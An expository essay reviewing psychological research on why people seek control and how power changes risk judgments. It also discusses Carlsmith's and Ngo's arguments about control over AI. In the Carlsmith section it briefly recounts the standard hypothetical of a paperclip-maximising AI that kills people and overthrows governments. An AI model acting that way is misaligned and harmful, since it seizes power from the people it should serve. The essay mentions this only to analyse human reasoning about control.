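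Among people who preferred the sums, which had come first in the session, 80 percent picked box A for themselves but only 68 percent picked it for somebody else. They may have had a hunch that A stood for the first task and doubted that a stranger would share it.

Sloof and von Siemens estimate that the illusion might explain at least 44 percent of the average offer. This estimate is uncertain because the correlation between the illusion and the offers was weak (0.19) and the experimenters did not create the illusion, so some other trait could lead people both to overrate their choices and to pay for them. The same two economists reached the same conclusions in a further experiment in Frankfurt, published in 2017. Other researchers who put money at stake have found no illusion of control. In the Zurich experiment, 91 percent of principals would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their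 earnings. Perhaps people are more inclined to overrate their choices than their dice rolls.

People sometimes give up money for control even without a mistaken belief. *The intrinsic value of choice* describes an experiment in which participants sacrificed rewards to make their own choices, whether they stood to gain or lose money. Overconfidence did not explain this, and the participants seemed to know they were giving something up.

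A decision about a new technology can resemble the choice between the two boxes. If nobody yet knows which of several designs is safe, the founder of a laboratory may sincerely believe that the choice is safer in his hands, even though he knows no more than his rivals. But he may also know more than they do, so an outsider would have to compare what each of them knows before calling his belief an illusion.

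### What people hope to get from power

The psychologist Joris Lammers and colleagues (2016) asked whether people who want power seek influence or autonomy. They ran nine studies, both surveys and experiments, with participants in Europe, the United States and India. Experiencing power as autonomy predicted how much people desired it, while experiencing it as influence did not. People's desire for power subsided when they gained autonomy, but not when they gained influence.

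Earlier experiments by Ena Inesi and colleagues support the same conclusion. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control*, people who lacked power wanted more choice, and people who had plenty of choice strove less for power. The researchers suspected that power and choice both satisfy a single need for control, since power is control over what others do and choice is control over what happens to oneself.

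If this is right, many people who seek control of a technology would settle for a reliable assurance that nobody else will use it to rule them. But some may try to control others in order to be free of them, as in Hobbes's argument about safety.

People also have a reason to play down any wish for influence. *Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power* asked several hundred Americans on an online work platform to imagine either powerful or powerless people. The participants expected the powerful to be more likely to lie and cheat. In later studies, describing a person as having more influence or more autonomy led participants to expect worse behaviour from him. Someone who wants to direct others might therefore prefer to say he wants to be free. This is less of a problem where Lammers and colleagues changed people's autonomy or influence and observed the effect on their desire for power, though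 they still had to measure that desire.

Ferreira and colleagues found no taste for independence, which seems to contradict Lammers and colleagues, but much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams categorized motives. Lammers and colleagues' questionnaire items on autonomy cover both following one's own wishes and being independent of other people. Following one's own wishes is close to what Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance, the one motive they found. Both teams found that wanting to direct others matters less than one might expect. Pikulina and Tergiman's results are harder to reconcile with this finding, and suggest that the desire for influence appears when people can affect someone directly.

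### The power motive in stories and speeches

Participants in these games and surveys knew they were making choices about control. The psychologists David McClelland and David Winter used a more indirect method, picture stories like those that Köllner and Schultheiss compared with questionnaires. In a story about a ship's captain talking to another man, for example, coders look for characters who try to have an impact on other people. They count threats and attacks, but also persuasion, attempts to impress, concern about reputation, and help or advice that nobody asked for. The more of these a story contains, the higher the writer's score for the power motive.

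Winter developed his version of the coding in the early 1970s by comparing stories from people in different states of mind. Some had just watched a film of President Kennedy's inauguration, which he expected to arouse thoughts of power. He treated the themes that were more common in their stories as signs of the power motive. Winter later applied similar rules to speeches and government documents, counting power images per thousand words. A leader's promise to drive back an enemy would count as a power image, as would a promise to send a neighbour help it had not requested.

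McClelland and Winter did not regard the motive as bad in itself. Later psychologists built on their work to distinguish a personalised form, the desire for power for one's own status and prestige, from a socialised form, the desire for power to benefit others. McClelland took restraint as one sign of the socialised form, and measured it by how often the word "not" occurred in a person's stories. This distinction is about why people want power, so it is separate from the one between influence and autonomy. For example, a doctor who takes over a failing hospital to save its patients wants influence for a socialised reason.

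The findings on war are the most relevant to dangerous technologies. Winter found that American presidents who used more power imagery in their inaugural addresses were more likely to take the country into a war. In *Power, Affiliation, and War* (1993), he examined nearly four centuries of British monarchs' speeches to Parliament, along with government messages from the crisis of 1914 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. War tended to follow when the texts contained a lot of power imagery and showed little concern for friendly relations, which he called affiliation, while the opposite pattern went with peace.

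The speeches are better evidence that the language of governments changes before wars than that certain leaders start wars because they love power. Presidents have speechwriters, and a British monarch reads out what the ministers have written, so the scores may reflect the mood of a government more than the motives of a person. A leader who already expects a war also has good reason to talk about strength, so the danger may produce the imagery. There have been few presidents and fewer wars, and whether a country goes to war also depends on its opponents. Story scores can change with the pictures and the occasion, and Köllner and Schultheiss found that their correlation with questionnaires is near zero, which leaves it uncertain what either one measures.

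### People who seek high office or found companies

Experiments with students are weak evidence about the few people who try to lead a government or a laboratory. The samples from six countries were drawn from the general population, but people who seek great power may still differ from it. Suppose one person in twenty strongly enjoys power over others and is ten times as likely as anyone else to apply for a certain post. Such people would make up about a third of the applicants (10 out of every 29), although they would be rare in a survey of the public. An organisation that promotes the most eager applicants would raise their share further.

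The small stakes are a harder problem to overcome. Doubling the payoffs in Zurich doubled the value of a decision, but participants earned an average of only 75 francs in the whole session. Nobody can safely extrapolate from that to a decision about a weapon or an AI system. Responsibility for a possible disaster might make control more attractive to some people and unbearable to others. Bartling and colleagues suggest that the value of a decision could become negative when every option has an undesirable outcome.

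Career choices offer some evidence at higher stakes. Bartling and colleagues cite research showing that entrepreneurs in effect give up earnings to be self-employed (Hamilton 2000) and that scientists accept less pay for more freedom in their work (Stern 2004). They also mention the merger of the drug companies Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham, which failed in 1998 because the executives could not agree on who would decide what. The companies merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive retired. These cases suggest that some people will give up a lot for control, but entrepreneurs may also overestimate their prospects, and executives who disagree about who should be in charge may sincerely disagree about who would do the job better.

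Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White (2001) distinguished two ways people gain status. Dominance wins deference through fear, and prestige wins it through skill or knowledge that others admire. Joey Cheng, Jessica Tracy and colleagues (2013) had small groups of strangers solve a problem together, and found that both dominant and prestigious members gained influence, although the others liked only the prestigious ones. A scientist with a rare skill can therefore gain a say over a technology without threatening anyone, but may still enjoy command once he has it.

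Other researchers study the "dark" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy. Ashley Watts, Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues (2013) used experts' ratings of American presidents and found more grandiose narcissism among them than in the general population. The more narcissistic presidents did better in historians' rankings, but were also more likely to behave unethically and to face impeachment attempts. The experts knew how each presidency had turned out, which may have influenced their ratings. The study also covered only people who won, so it cannot show whether narcissism made them run for office, helped them win or increased once they held office.

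In the experiment with the two boxes, Sloof and von Siemens asked participants about Machiavellianism, the need for power and the intention to start a company. None of these reliably predicted how much they would pay for control. But participants who were more Machiavellian had a stronger illusion of control, which suggests that people who are willing to manipulate others may also overrate what their own decisions can achieve. The worst outcome in the experiment was five minutes of counting letters, so it doesn't show how much people would pay to control something that frightened them.

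## How does fear of catastrophe turn into a wish for control?

People who fear a catastrophe may want to control the danger themselves, or they may just want somebody competent to control it. Psychologists have mostly studied the second wish. People who want control for themselves must also believe that they would do better than anyone else who might take charge. Two writers on AI, Joe Carlsmith and Richard Ngo, have tried to explain how people come to think and act that way.

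### Looking for control elsewhere

According to the theory of *compensatory control*, people who feel they lack control over their own lives look for order or control from another source, such as a god or a government. Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008) tested this idea in five studies in *God and the government*. In the first, participants wrote about a pleasant event from the past few months. Some had to choose an event they had total control over, and others an event they had no control over. Half of the participants then rated how likely it is that God, or some other nonhuman entity, controls what happens in the universe. The other half rated their belief in God as a creator.

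Among participants asked about a controlling God, those who had written about a memory of lacking control believed more strongly. The kind of memory made no difference among those asked about a creator, which suggested that participants wanted control in particular and not just the general comfort of religion.

However, the main comparison was between groups of only nine people, so a striking result could easily be a fluke. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, calculated that such a small experiment had at most a 17 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size that later research suggested.

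Kay and colleagues also studied governments. In one experiment, participants who felt less control defended their social and political system more strongly. In survey data from 67 nations, a lower sense of personal control was associated with more support for government control. In the last experiment, when the researchers cast doubt on the usefulness of outside systems, participants had a stronger illusion that they themselves were in control. If that result is right, a scientist who loses faith in her government may start to overestimate what she can do herself. This would connect compensatory control with the illusion of control that Sloof and von Siemens measured.

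In 2015, Mark Landau and colleagues reviewed 55 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between threats to people's control and their attraction to various kinds of order. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder found an apparent error in that analysis. After they corrected it and allowed for unpublished studies that found no effect, the correlation fell to 0.186. They also ran seven experiments, reported in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, and found no effect of threatened control on magical thinking, paranormal beliefs or belief in conspiracies.

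Hoogeveen and colleagues repeated the experiment about God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. The team included Aaron Kay, who led the original research, and settled the analysis before collecting data. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans who remembered lacking control averaged 3.37, compared with 3.20 for those who remembered having it. In the Netherlands the difference went the other way (2.55 against 2.76). The results in both countries were more likely if the memory had no effect than if it had the predicted one, by a factor of about five in the Netherlands and about eleven in the United States.

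Recalling these memories also did not change how much control people felt they had over their lives. One participant, asked to recall a pleasant event he could not control, described a neighbour secretly paying for dinner. A memory like that seems unlikely to make anyone turn to a god. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against this way of making people feel powerless than against the theory.

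Americans who generally felt less in control believed somewhat more in a controlling God, but Dutch people who felt less in control did not. Even in America the belief may have come first, since someone who thinks God plans everything has reason to think she controls less. The cause is similarly unclear for belief in conspiracy theories. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* reports two experiments in which reminding people of lacking control did not increase their belief in conspiracies, although people who felt less mastery over their lives believed in them more.

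Some people who feel powerless seem to look for control elsewhere, but experimenters have struggled to show that the feeling causes the search. People's responses to remembering a free dinner are also weak evidence of how they respond to the threat of nuclear war.

### Support for dominant leaders

In *When the appeal of a dominant leader is greater than a prestige leader*, Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017) asked whether economic uncertainty makes voters prefer dominant leaders to prestigious ones, a distinction drawn from Henrich and Gil-White. Their three studies had more than 140,000 participants in 69 countries.

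In the United States, voters in postal areas with higher combined rates of poverty, unemployment and empty housing were more likely to prefer Donald Trump to Hillary Clinton before the 2016 election. Study participants had rated Trump as the more dominant of the two. Internationally, when unemployment rose in a country, more people there wanted a strong leader who did not have to bother with parliament and elections. Feeling a lack of personal control statistically accounted for part of the connection.

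Jiménez, Flitton and Mesoudi (2021), in *When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?*, re-examined much of the same data and disagreed. They found that economic uncertainty and conflict between groups were also associated with a preference for prestigious leaders. Voters' political ideology predicted the choice between Trump and Clinton better than economic uncertainty did. People also tended to see a leader who shared their ideology as prestigious and an opponent as dominant, so calling a leader "dominant" may partly reflect political disagreement.

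This criticism weakens the claim that frightened people want a bully. It fits better with the broader claim that uncertain times make people more supportive of several kinds of strong leadership. Under either claim, the people who feel insecure do not ask to lead. A public that fears a new technology might give great power to whoever promises to control it, even if few people want that power themselves.

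A frightened person may refuse to let someone else manage the danger because she knows that the official in charge is incompetent, or that no official is in charge. She may also have a more general reason to distrust anyone but herself.

### An argument for steering the future

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reconstructed one line of reasoning from fear of catastrophe to a wish for control in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He summarised it in a lecture in October 2024. He drew on debates about whether AI could destroy humanity, and above all on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who did much to popularise that fear. We can set out the reasoning in five steps.

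1. Nature is indifferent. No God or other good force makes sure that things turn out well.
2. Intelligence does not bring good values. A chess program that gets better at chess does not begin to care about the weak.
3. Processes that nobody steers do not reliably produce good outcomes, and neither does competition.
4. A good future therefore depends on someone with good values steering towards it.
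5. Minds can differ about what is good even after careful thought, and nothing outside them settles who is right. By "good values" each person can only mean her own, so her own values must steer.

Carlsmith calls the distrust in the first two steps "deep atheism". A religious person might trust God, and an optimist might trust any sufficiently intelligent being to work out what is right, but a deep atheist trusts neither. On this view, if a mind that cared only about paperclips thought harder about its values, it would get clearer about what counts as a paperclip but would not come to care about people.

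Carlsmith calls the resulting wish for control "yang", his term for acting and controlling, as opposed to "yin", receiving and letting go. He points out that letting go usually requires trust. Someone who cares how things turn out but does not steer them is hoping that whatever determines the result will make it good, and the first three steps remove her reasons for that hope.

Two arguments support the third step. The first is that most ways of arranging the matter in a room would be worthless, though not bad, so an arrangement that nobody chose will probably be worthless too. Carlsmith admits that this is a hazy intuition. The second is that competition rewards power, so anyone willing to sacrifice something good for more power is more likely to win. The strength of this argument depends on how much power a competitor gives up by being good. A firm that cheats its customers, for example,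 may gain on an honest rival for a year and then lose everybody's trust.

In Tarsney's comparison, a person who dreads one outcome should want a veto, which lets her rule that outcome out. But if nearly every future is worthless, ruling out one of them hardly helps. She has to direct what happens to get one of the few good ones. A fear of human extinction can therefore grow into a wish for control if the person also believes that almost any future she doesn't choose will be worthless.

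### Why small differences in values start to matter

Writers on AI risk often treat humanity as a single team with shared values. Carlsmith notices that the reasoning for distrusting AIs with different values also applies between people. Someone who distrusts any powerful mind whose values differ from her own has some reason to distrust her best friend.

Friends with different values agree on most everyday decisions because they have few options. Suppose Ben judges a world only by its comfort, while Anna multiplies its comfort by its freedom because she thinks comfort is worthless without freedom. Both will welcome a new medicine that makes people more comfortable without affecting their freedom.

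If Anna alone decided how to divide 100 units of resources between comfort and freedom, she would put 50 into each and score the result 50 × 50, or 2,500. If Ben decided, he would put all 100 into comfort, which Anna would score 100 × 0, or zero. Although the two friends agreed about the medicine, Anna would find a world run by Ben as worthless as one full of paperclips. Writers on AI call this the "fragility of value".

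Other small disagreements are less dangerous. Suppose instead that Anna values parks 10 percent more than concert halls, and Ben has the opposite preference. If Ben covers the world with concert halls, Anna still gets about 91 percent of what she could have had. The outcome is much worse for Anna if Ben leaves out something she considers essential than if he only weighs the same things a little differently.

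Ben's indifference to freedom also does much less harm if he has to share the world with Anna and many others than if he can rearrange everything. Carlsmith adds that people differ in how much they would gain from great power. Someone whose wants are easily satisfied, or who cares only about the next few decades, has little reason to fight over the distant future.

One could reply that humans would agree if they thought for long enough, and that AI systems would not. Carlsmith thinks debates about AI often assume this without saying so, and he had not heard a good argument for it. Someone who doubts it could see the head of a rival laboratory as a threat even if that rival is just as careful about accidents.

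Some writers have concluded that preventing catastrophe would require someone to hold enormous power. Carlsmith discusses the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that competition would gradually destroy everything people value unless somebody put a "Gardener" in charge of the whole universe. Alexander knew that perfect coordination brings a risk of rule by someone like Stalin. Yudkowsky thought that saving humanity would require someone to use AI to stop everybody else from building AI that destroys the world. To show how much power this would take, he gave the example of burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, though he said he did not advocate doing so. Anyone able to do that could probably use the same power for many other purposes.

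### What Carlsmith fears and what he would keep

Carlsmith's first worry is about the rules that let people live together. In the usual story, an AI that wants paperclips kills people, steals and overthrows governments. These acts would be wrong even if the AI planned to fill the universe with happy people. But someone who thinks the AI's only fault is wanting paperclips has lost an important reason not to do the same things for a better cause.

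Carlsmith also worries about people who try to decide what later generations will value. The economist Robin Hanson has accused those who fear AI of treating it as a hated outsider. Hanson argues that human values will drift anyway, so our descendants may seem as alien to us as any machine. Carlsmith thinks Hanson underestimates how different AI systems could be from people but has found a real difficulty. If the prospect of alien values justifies controlling machines, it seems to justify controlling our descendants too. Carlsmith answers that it matters how we influence them. It is acceptable to persuade someone in a debate but not to brainwash her, even if she would end up with the same opinions.

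People are suspicious of anyone who wants to rule, and Carlsmith takes that suspicion seriously. Many people value power and status for their own sake, and many rulers have said they meant well.

Carlsmith does not conclude that the premises are false, since a claim may be true even if somebody could use it to justify terrible things. He finds some forms of deep atheism plausible and praises some kinds of control. Smallpox was natural, and people were right to eradicate it. He recalls Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who tried to live gently among grizzly bears until one ate him. Kindness towards a powerful creature does not make it safe, and Carlsmith thinks the same could be true of AI.

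Carlsmith would revise the step that leads from "my values are the ones I care about" to "my values must steer everything". Most people's values already include leaving others alone. A woman may think her neighbour is wasting his evenings listening to noise music in his garden, but she has no right to reorganise his life, though she may intervene if he is torturing somebody. Carlsmith groups such habits as "niceness/liberalism/boundaries" and thinks they also help people with different values to cooperate. In the example above, Anna could then resist an attempt by Ben to abolish freedom without trying to run the world herself.

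This step is the most promising place to resist the argument, because rejecting it does not require any optimism about nature, intelligence or competition.

Carlsmith interprets one strand of a debate. He did not survey anyone's motives, so his account shows how a frightened person could reason their way to wanting control, but not how many people have done so. He describes the direction certain ideas push people, whether or not Yudkowsky or anyone else follows them to their conclusion. He also stresses that people do not need this philosophy to fear AI, since fundamentalist Christians, for example, do not want machines to kill everyone either.

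### Ngo's account of a movement that gathers power

*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) argued that the AI safety community, the loose network of people trying to prevent AI disasters, is *structurally power-seeking*. Its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, and try to control how developers shape the values of AI systems. They also recruit students, prefer to hire and fund people who share their concern, and try to keep some research and models from being released. Ngo did not accuse them of selfishness, and he thought some of these actions might be right.

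He gave three reasons why this community seeks power more than most other advocacy groups. Many of its members are consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and power is an obvious way to get results. Someone who cares more about duties or good character may find the pursuit of power distasteful even when it would work. Members also feel urgency and responsibility, because many believe the rest of the world will act too late and somebody needs a central plan. Finally, the community focuses on elites with similar motives, partly because it is young and the risks are abstract.

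Ngo argued that outsiders resist because they cannot easily check why somebody wants power. People often invent good reasons after deciding to seek power, so a sensible outsider gives more weight to who would gain it than to the reasons offered. As examples of resistance, Ngo cited critics who attacked companies for not releasing their models, objected to the influence of billionaire donors, and asked whose values AI systems would follow. Ngo also cited a movement for faster progress that formed around open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

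A person who thinks it is her job to "ensure" a good outcome is especially likely to try to control other people, because they might behave unreasonably and ruin her plan. When they resist, her plan suffers, so she becomes more worried and seeks even more control.

This loop does not have to keep growing. If each attempt at control provokes enough resistance to cause another attempt half as large, the process dies down, and the attempts add up to twice the first one (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...). If each new attempt is 1.2 times as large as the last, the attempts grow until something else stops them. Ngo did not measure which case is closer to the truth. A setback may also teach people to compromise, and then there is no loop.

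Ngo recommended focusing more on legitimacy, for instance by informing the public and designing ways to prevent anyone from gaining too much power. He also wanted the community to care more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI. He thought people should make contributions that will help if others cooperate, instead of trying to guarantee success.

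### Objections and later developments

Every effective movement seeks influence. Campaigners against smoking raised money, lobbied governments and recruited supporters, and few people would call that a grab for power. Ngo conceded that nobody can get anything done without some structural power-seeking. But that term then covers both a volunteer who collects signatures and a group that wants to decide which AI models anyone may build, even though the group deserves far more scrutiny. Ngo bases his claim that AI safety seeks power more than most other movements do on his three reasons, not on a comparison of budgets, appointments or demands.

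Another objection is that Ngo's essay focuses on the safety community rather than the companies that build AI. Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote it, and said so in the essay. OpenAI was trying to build a technology that could give its owners much more power than any campaign group has, and some of what he described was an attempt to restrain companies like it. Ngo agreed that AGI companies are strongly power-seeking, but he chose to write about the safety community because the public already expects companies to behave that way. This is a fair reason for choosing a subject, but a reader who saw only his list could get the wrong idea of who held most of the power.

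Others accepted Ngo's description but drew a different lesson. He had warned that as AI became more important, people who are very good at winning power struggles would get involved. Will Aldred replied that the safety community could also become better at winning power struggles, though he admitted this would be uncooperative. Lukas Gloor doubted that competence and concern about AI are separate, since someone who ignores a serious risk may well lack an important skill. Ngo answered that people who take abstract ideas seriously often lack a different skill, acting well in complicated, fast-moving situations.

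A reader later argued in a comment on *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that Ngo had greatly underestimated how hard it is to avoid polarisation. On this view, American voters are split into such hostile camps that any prominent issue will divide them, at least without electoral reform. AI safety campaigners would then face a trade-off, because the public attention they need to get laws passed would also make the issue partisan.

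If the reader is right, the movement will face a backlash even if it behaves modestly. But modest behaviour may still affect how severe the backlash is, and the comment gives no evidence against this. Comparing countries could help test whether the electoral system is the main cause. If it is, AI safety should become less divisive in countries with proportional representation, even where campaigners seek just as much influence.

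Ngo returned to the subject in March 2025 with a talk, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*. In the discussion afterward, David Mathers argued that the political left could easily come to worry about AI concentrating power, because it already distrusted large technology companies. Ngo agreed about corporate power, but thought that political insiders would find it hard to oppose the growth of state power. He also accepted that the future was uncertain and that he should watch for signs of change.

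Two other participants disagreed about whether a new AI product concentrated power or spread it. A commenter, Larks, pointed out that image generators let anyone make pictures in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli, which only a few people could do before. Ozzie Gooen replied that the studio had lost some control over its style and that a few AI companies had gained it. Larks was describing "power to" and Gooen "power over", and both kinds of power can increase at once. Ngo expects outsiders to judge a group by its effect on the balance of power, but to do that they have to decide which kind matters more.

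Ngo also said that the people he knew who worked on AI policy inside government were the most inclined to see the danger as anarchy, meaning too little control. He was reporting his own conversations. If the pattern is real, working in government may make people more afraid of disorder, or people who already fear disorder may be more likely to work there.

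## Does holding power change how people judge danger?

People who seek control of a technology because they fear it assume they will stay careful once they have it. The leading psychological theory of power gives reason to doubt this. It holds that people with power mostly notice what they could gain, while people without it watch for threats. Experiments support parts of the theory, but the support is weak when people have to take real risks, which matters most for dangerous technologies.

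### Rewards and threats

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, defined power as a person's relative capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them, which is a form of "power over". They distinguished it from status (the respect others grant someone), authority (which comes with a formal role) and dominance (behaviour aimed at getting power). For example, a widely admired retired physicist may have high status but almost no power.

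In this theory, two systems guide behaviour. The approach system moves people to pursue rewards and opportunities, while the inhibition system makes them stop and check when they face threats or punishment. Powerful people have more rewards within reach and fewer people who can interfere with them, so their approach system should be more active. People with little power depend on others who can punish them, so they should be more alert to threats.

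Keltner and colleagues drew twelve predictions from this idea. They expected powerful people to feel happier, think more quickly and automatically, and act with less restraint, sometimes inappropriately. They expected people without power to feel worse, think more deliberately, and pay more attention to threats and to what others want. They also discussed conditions that could alter these effects, such as having to answer to others or holding a position that might not last.

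If the theory is right, a junior engineer who could lose her job over an accident will think a lot about accidents, while a director nobody can fire will think more about what the machine could achieve. A person might therefore seek control out of fear and become less afraid after getting it, even though the machine is just as dangerous as before.

### Four sets of experiments

The best-known evidence on power and risk comes from five studies by Anderson and Galinsky (2006). In the first two, participants who generally felt powerful, or whom the researchers had put in a powerful frame of mind, were more optimistic about risks. In the third, the researchers activated the idea of power without participants noticing, which affected how much risk they preferred for both gains and losses. In the fourth, participants in a powerful frame of mind were more willing to have unprotected sex. In the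 fifth, negotiators who felt powerful revealed more about what they wanted, which is risky because the other side can exploit it.

According to the summary of *Power, optimism, and risk taking*, powerful participants made riskier choices because they thought there was less danger, not because they were more confident in their own abilities. The effect was weaker when the powerful person felt responsible for others, so it may also be weaker in people who seek power out of duty. A press release on Newswise applied the findings to heads of state and chief executives, but the participants were students.

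Nathanael Fast and colleagues (2009) linked power to the illusion of control. Participants who had recalled either having power or being under someone else's control could win money by predicting the roll of a die. They chose whether to roll it themselves or let the experimenter do it. Everyone who had recalled having power chose to roll, compared with 58 percent of those who had recalled lacking it and 69 percent of a comparison group. However, each group had only about a dozen people, and rolling the die was free, so even a slight preference could have produced this result. Nearly all the principals in Zurich declined to roll the dice when they had to pay to do so.

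In 2012, Fast and colleagues reported five experiments on overconfidence. People who felt powerful overestimated how much they knew and lost money betting on their knowledge. The effect disappeared when the experimenters made them feel incompetent in the area where they held power. An expert who takes charge of her own field will rarely feel incompetent in it, so she may be especially prone to this error.

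Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) gave people real power over how much they and their followers would earn. These leaders could increase their own payment by choosing an option that left the group as a whole with less. Some had one follower and others had three, and some had more freedom in how much they could take. Leaders took more from the group when they had more followers or more freedom. Those who had scored as more honest behaved better at first, but having more power still affected them.

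This last experiment measured greed, whereas the others measured optimism and confidence. Greed and underestimating danger can each occur without the other. A laboratory director could become greedy, for example, and still recognize how dangerous her work is. The experiment's strength is that leaders could take something at their followers' expense, while participants in most other studies of power have no actual power.

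### The trouble with remembering power

*The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in a review of 399 experiments up to 2015, more than half of the attempts to make people powerful relied on asking them to recall, imagine or act out having power. Someone who has just written about bossing a colleague around can guess what the researcher is studying, and may answer later questions the way they think a powerful person should.

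Khademi and colleagues compared remembering power with holding a small amount of it. Some of their 1,633 online participants wrote about a time they had power over someone, or a time someone had power over them. The others were either "allocators", who divided five lottery tickets among five strangers and could keep none, or "observers", who only watched. In an earlier trial, allocators had felt about as powerful as people who remembered having power. The experimenters asked half of the participants how powerful they felt before giving them any decisions about risk.

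Participants later had to pick the study's purpose from a list and state its hypothesis. Of those who had done the writing task, 39 percent got it right, compared with 20 percent of those in the lottery groups. The figure was 46 percent among people who wrote about power and then rated how powerful they felt, and 7 percent among people in the lottery groups who did not rate their feelings.

Participants with power described themselves as about 4 percent more willing to take risks. All participants also did two tasks with real money at stake. In one they pumped up a digital balloon, earning a point for each puff but losing the round's points if it burst. In the other they chose between a sure payment and a 50 percent chance of seven dollars. Power made no detectable difference in either task. The estimates were precise enough to make it unlikely that power had an effect larger than about an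 eighth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ).

This result counts against a general tendency for power to make people reckless, but it doesn't show that earlier participants were just trying to please the researchers. The effect on self-ratings was not reliably larger in the versions that revealed the hypothesis. Handing out lottery tickets also involves very little power, and participants in the risk tasks gambled only with their own earnings, whereas most of the losses fall on other people if a dangerous technology goes wrong.

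Online workers have also seen these tasks too often. *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (Rinderknecht, 2019) reported that they widely dislike writing about past experiences of power, and 41 percent said they saw such tasks at least once a week. In Khademi and colleagues' sample, a quarter of those who did the writing task had seen one before, but excluding them did not change the results.

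The evidence is weaker for another way of making people feel powerful, the expansive "power pose". In an experiment with 42 people, standing in one reportedly changed their hormones and made them take more financial risks. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tried a similar experiment with 200 people and found no effect on risk-taking, although the pose did make participants feel more powerful. FORRT's replication database entry, *Power Posing*, lists two failed replications and one mixed result.

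However, the research on power as a whole is not just a collection of flukes. *Are many sex/gender differences really power differences* used a method called a p-curve to examine 59 findings from published experiments. When an effect is real, statistically significant results tend to have p-values far below the significance threshold, whereas the p-values of flukes are spread evenly below it. The published findings fit the pattern for real effects. But they would also fit it if participants had changed their behaviour because they guessed what the researcher wanted.

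### How large are the effects?

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), led by the management researcher Tyler Sabey, is the largest analysis so far, combining 1,712 results from 269,534 participants. It reports support for the theory of Keltner and colleagues. Power was linked more strongly with approach than with inhibition, and it affected behaviour more through feelings than through thoughts. In *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Sabey told the W. P. Carey School of Business that people who feel powerful are more inclined to take risks. The article adds that power increases attention to rewards more than it reduces attention to threats. A frightened founder who gains control of a laboratory might therefore notice its dangers almost as much as before, but find its opportunities more exciting.

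Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, combined results from 154 papers from 2003 to 2023. They separated the power people feel from the power that comes with their position, such as rank in an organisation or a chief executive's formal powers. The table gives the correlations, corrected for measurement error.

| Relation | Correlation | Samples |
|---|---|---|
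| Felt power and approach behaviour | 0.233 | 154 |
| Position and approach behaviour | 0.093 | 39 |
| Felt power and inhibited behaviour | −0.160 | 63 |
| Position and inhibited behaviour | 0.088 | 5 |

These effects are small. If felt power and boldness both follow a bell curve, about 57 percent of people who feel more powerful than average will also be bolder than average. The figure is about 53 percent for people with a higher position than average, and chance would give 50. The results also varied a lot. Wei and Jiao estimated that the correlation between felt power and approach behaviour falls between −0.15 and 0.55 in four fifths of cases, so in some settings people who feel powerful are more restrained. The correlation was stronger in countries where people accept unequal power more readily.

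The last row of the table contradicts the theory, which predicts that people in high positions are less inhibited. But that result comes from only five samples. Wei and Jiao also counted altruism and helping as inhibited behaviour, along with silence and withdrawal, so the result may only mean that people in senior positions help more. The analysis also suggests that position makes people bolder almost entirely by making them feel powerful, as the experiments on overconfidence found. If so, a director who is constantly aware of what she can't control may stay more cautious than one who feels in command.

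Many of these correlations come from questionnaires in which people rated their own power and behaviour. Confident people may rate themselves highly on both, even if neither affects the other. Combining hundreds of such studies makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this problem.

Evidence from companies avoids that problem but has others. Krista Lewellyn and Maureen Muller-Kahle (2012) compared American lenders and found that those with more powerful chief executives were more likely to specialise in subprime mortgages, loans to risky borrowers that later helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Subprime lending is closer to a dangerous technology, because many people besides the chief executive bore the losses. But a board that wanted rapid growth might have chosen a bold chief executive and given that person more power, in which case the power did not cause the risk-taking.

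Feeling powerful probably makes people somewhat bolder on average, holding a high position has a smaller effect, and nobody has shown that power makes people take more risks with dangerous technologies. A small effect could still matter near a threshold. Suppose a director will run an experiment only if she thinks the chance of a serious accident is below 1 percent. If her best estimate is 1.2 percent and the optimism from her new position lowers it by a quarter, to 0.9 percent, she goes ahead. If her estimate had been 5 percent, the same optimism would not have changed her decision.

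### Two accounts of corruption

Power could make people less careful about danger or less concerned about the people in danger. The second change is part of what people usually mean when they say power corrupts.

Yudkowsky proposed an evolutionary explanation in 2008. Suppose that among our ancestors, men who gained power and used it to favour themselves and their children left more descendants. A man who announced such a plan would have had trouble finding supporters, and one who faked public spirit might have been caught, because people lie badly. A man who sincerely believed that the old rulers were corrupt and that he would do better would have had the best chance of gaining power. Once in charge, he would have come to enjoy power and feel that he deserved its rewards, without ever having planned to betray anyone.

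Yudkowsky thought he had felt this pull himself. After a reporter wrote about him unfairly, he began writing his own account and realised he could tell only his side and nobody would stop him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure that took a few minutes to fade. He concluded that people corrupted by power are not a different kind of person from everyone else, though he thought people can resist the temptation.

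He admitted that this explanation might be a just-so story. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly egalitarian, and their members push back against anyone who tries to rise too far above the rest. Keltner and colleagues (2008) gave this pressure a larger role in their account of power, which drew on studies of primates. Subordinates can form alliances, so the powerful have to consider their demands. Evolution could therefore have favoured leaders who paid attention to their followers as well as leaders who exploited them.

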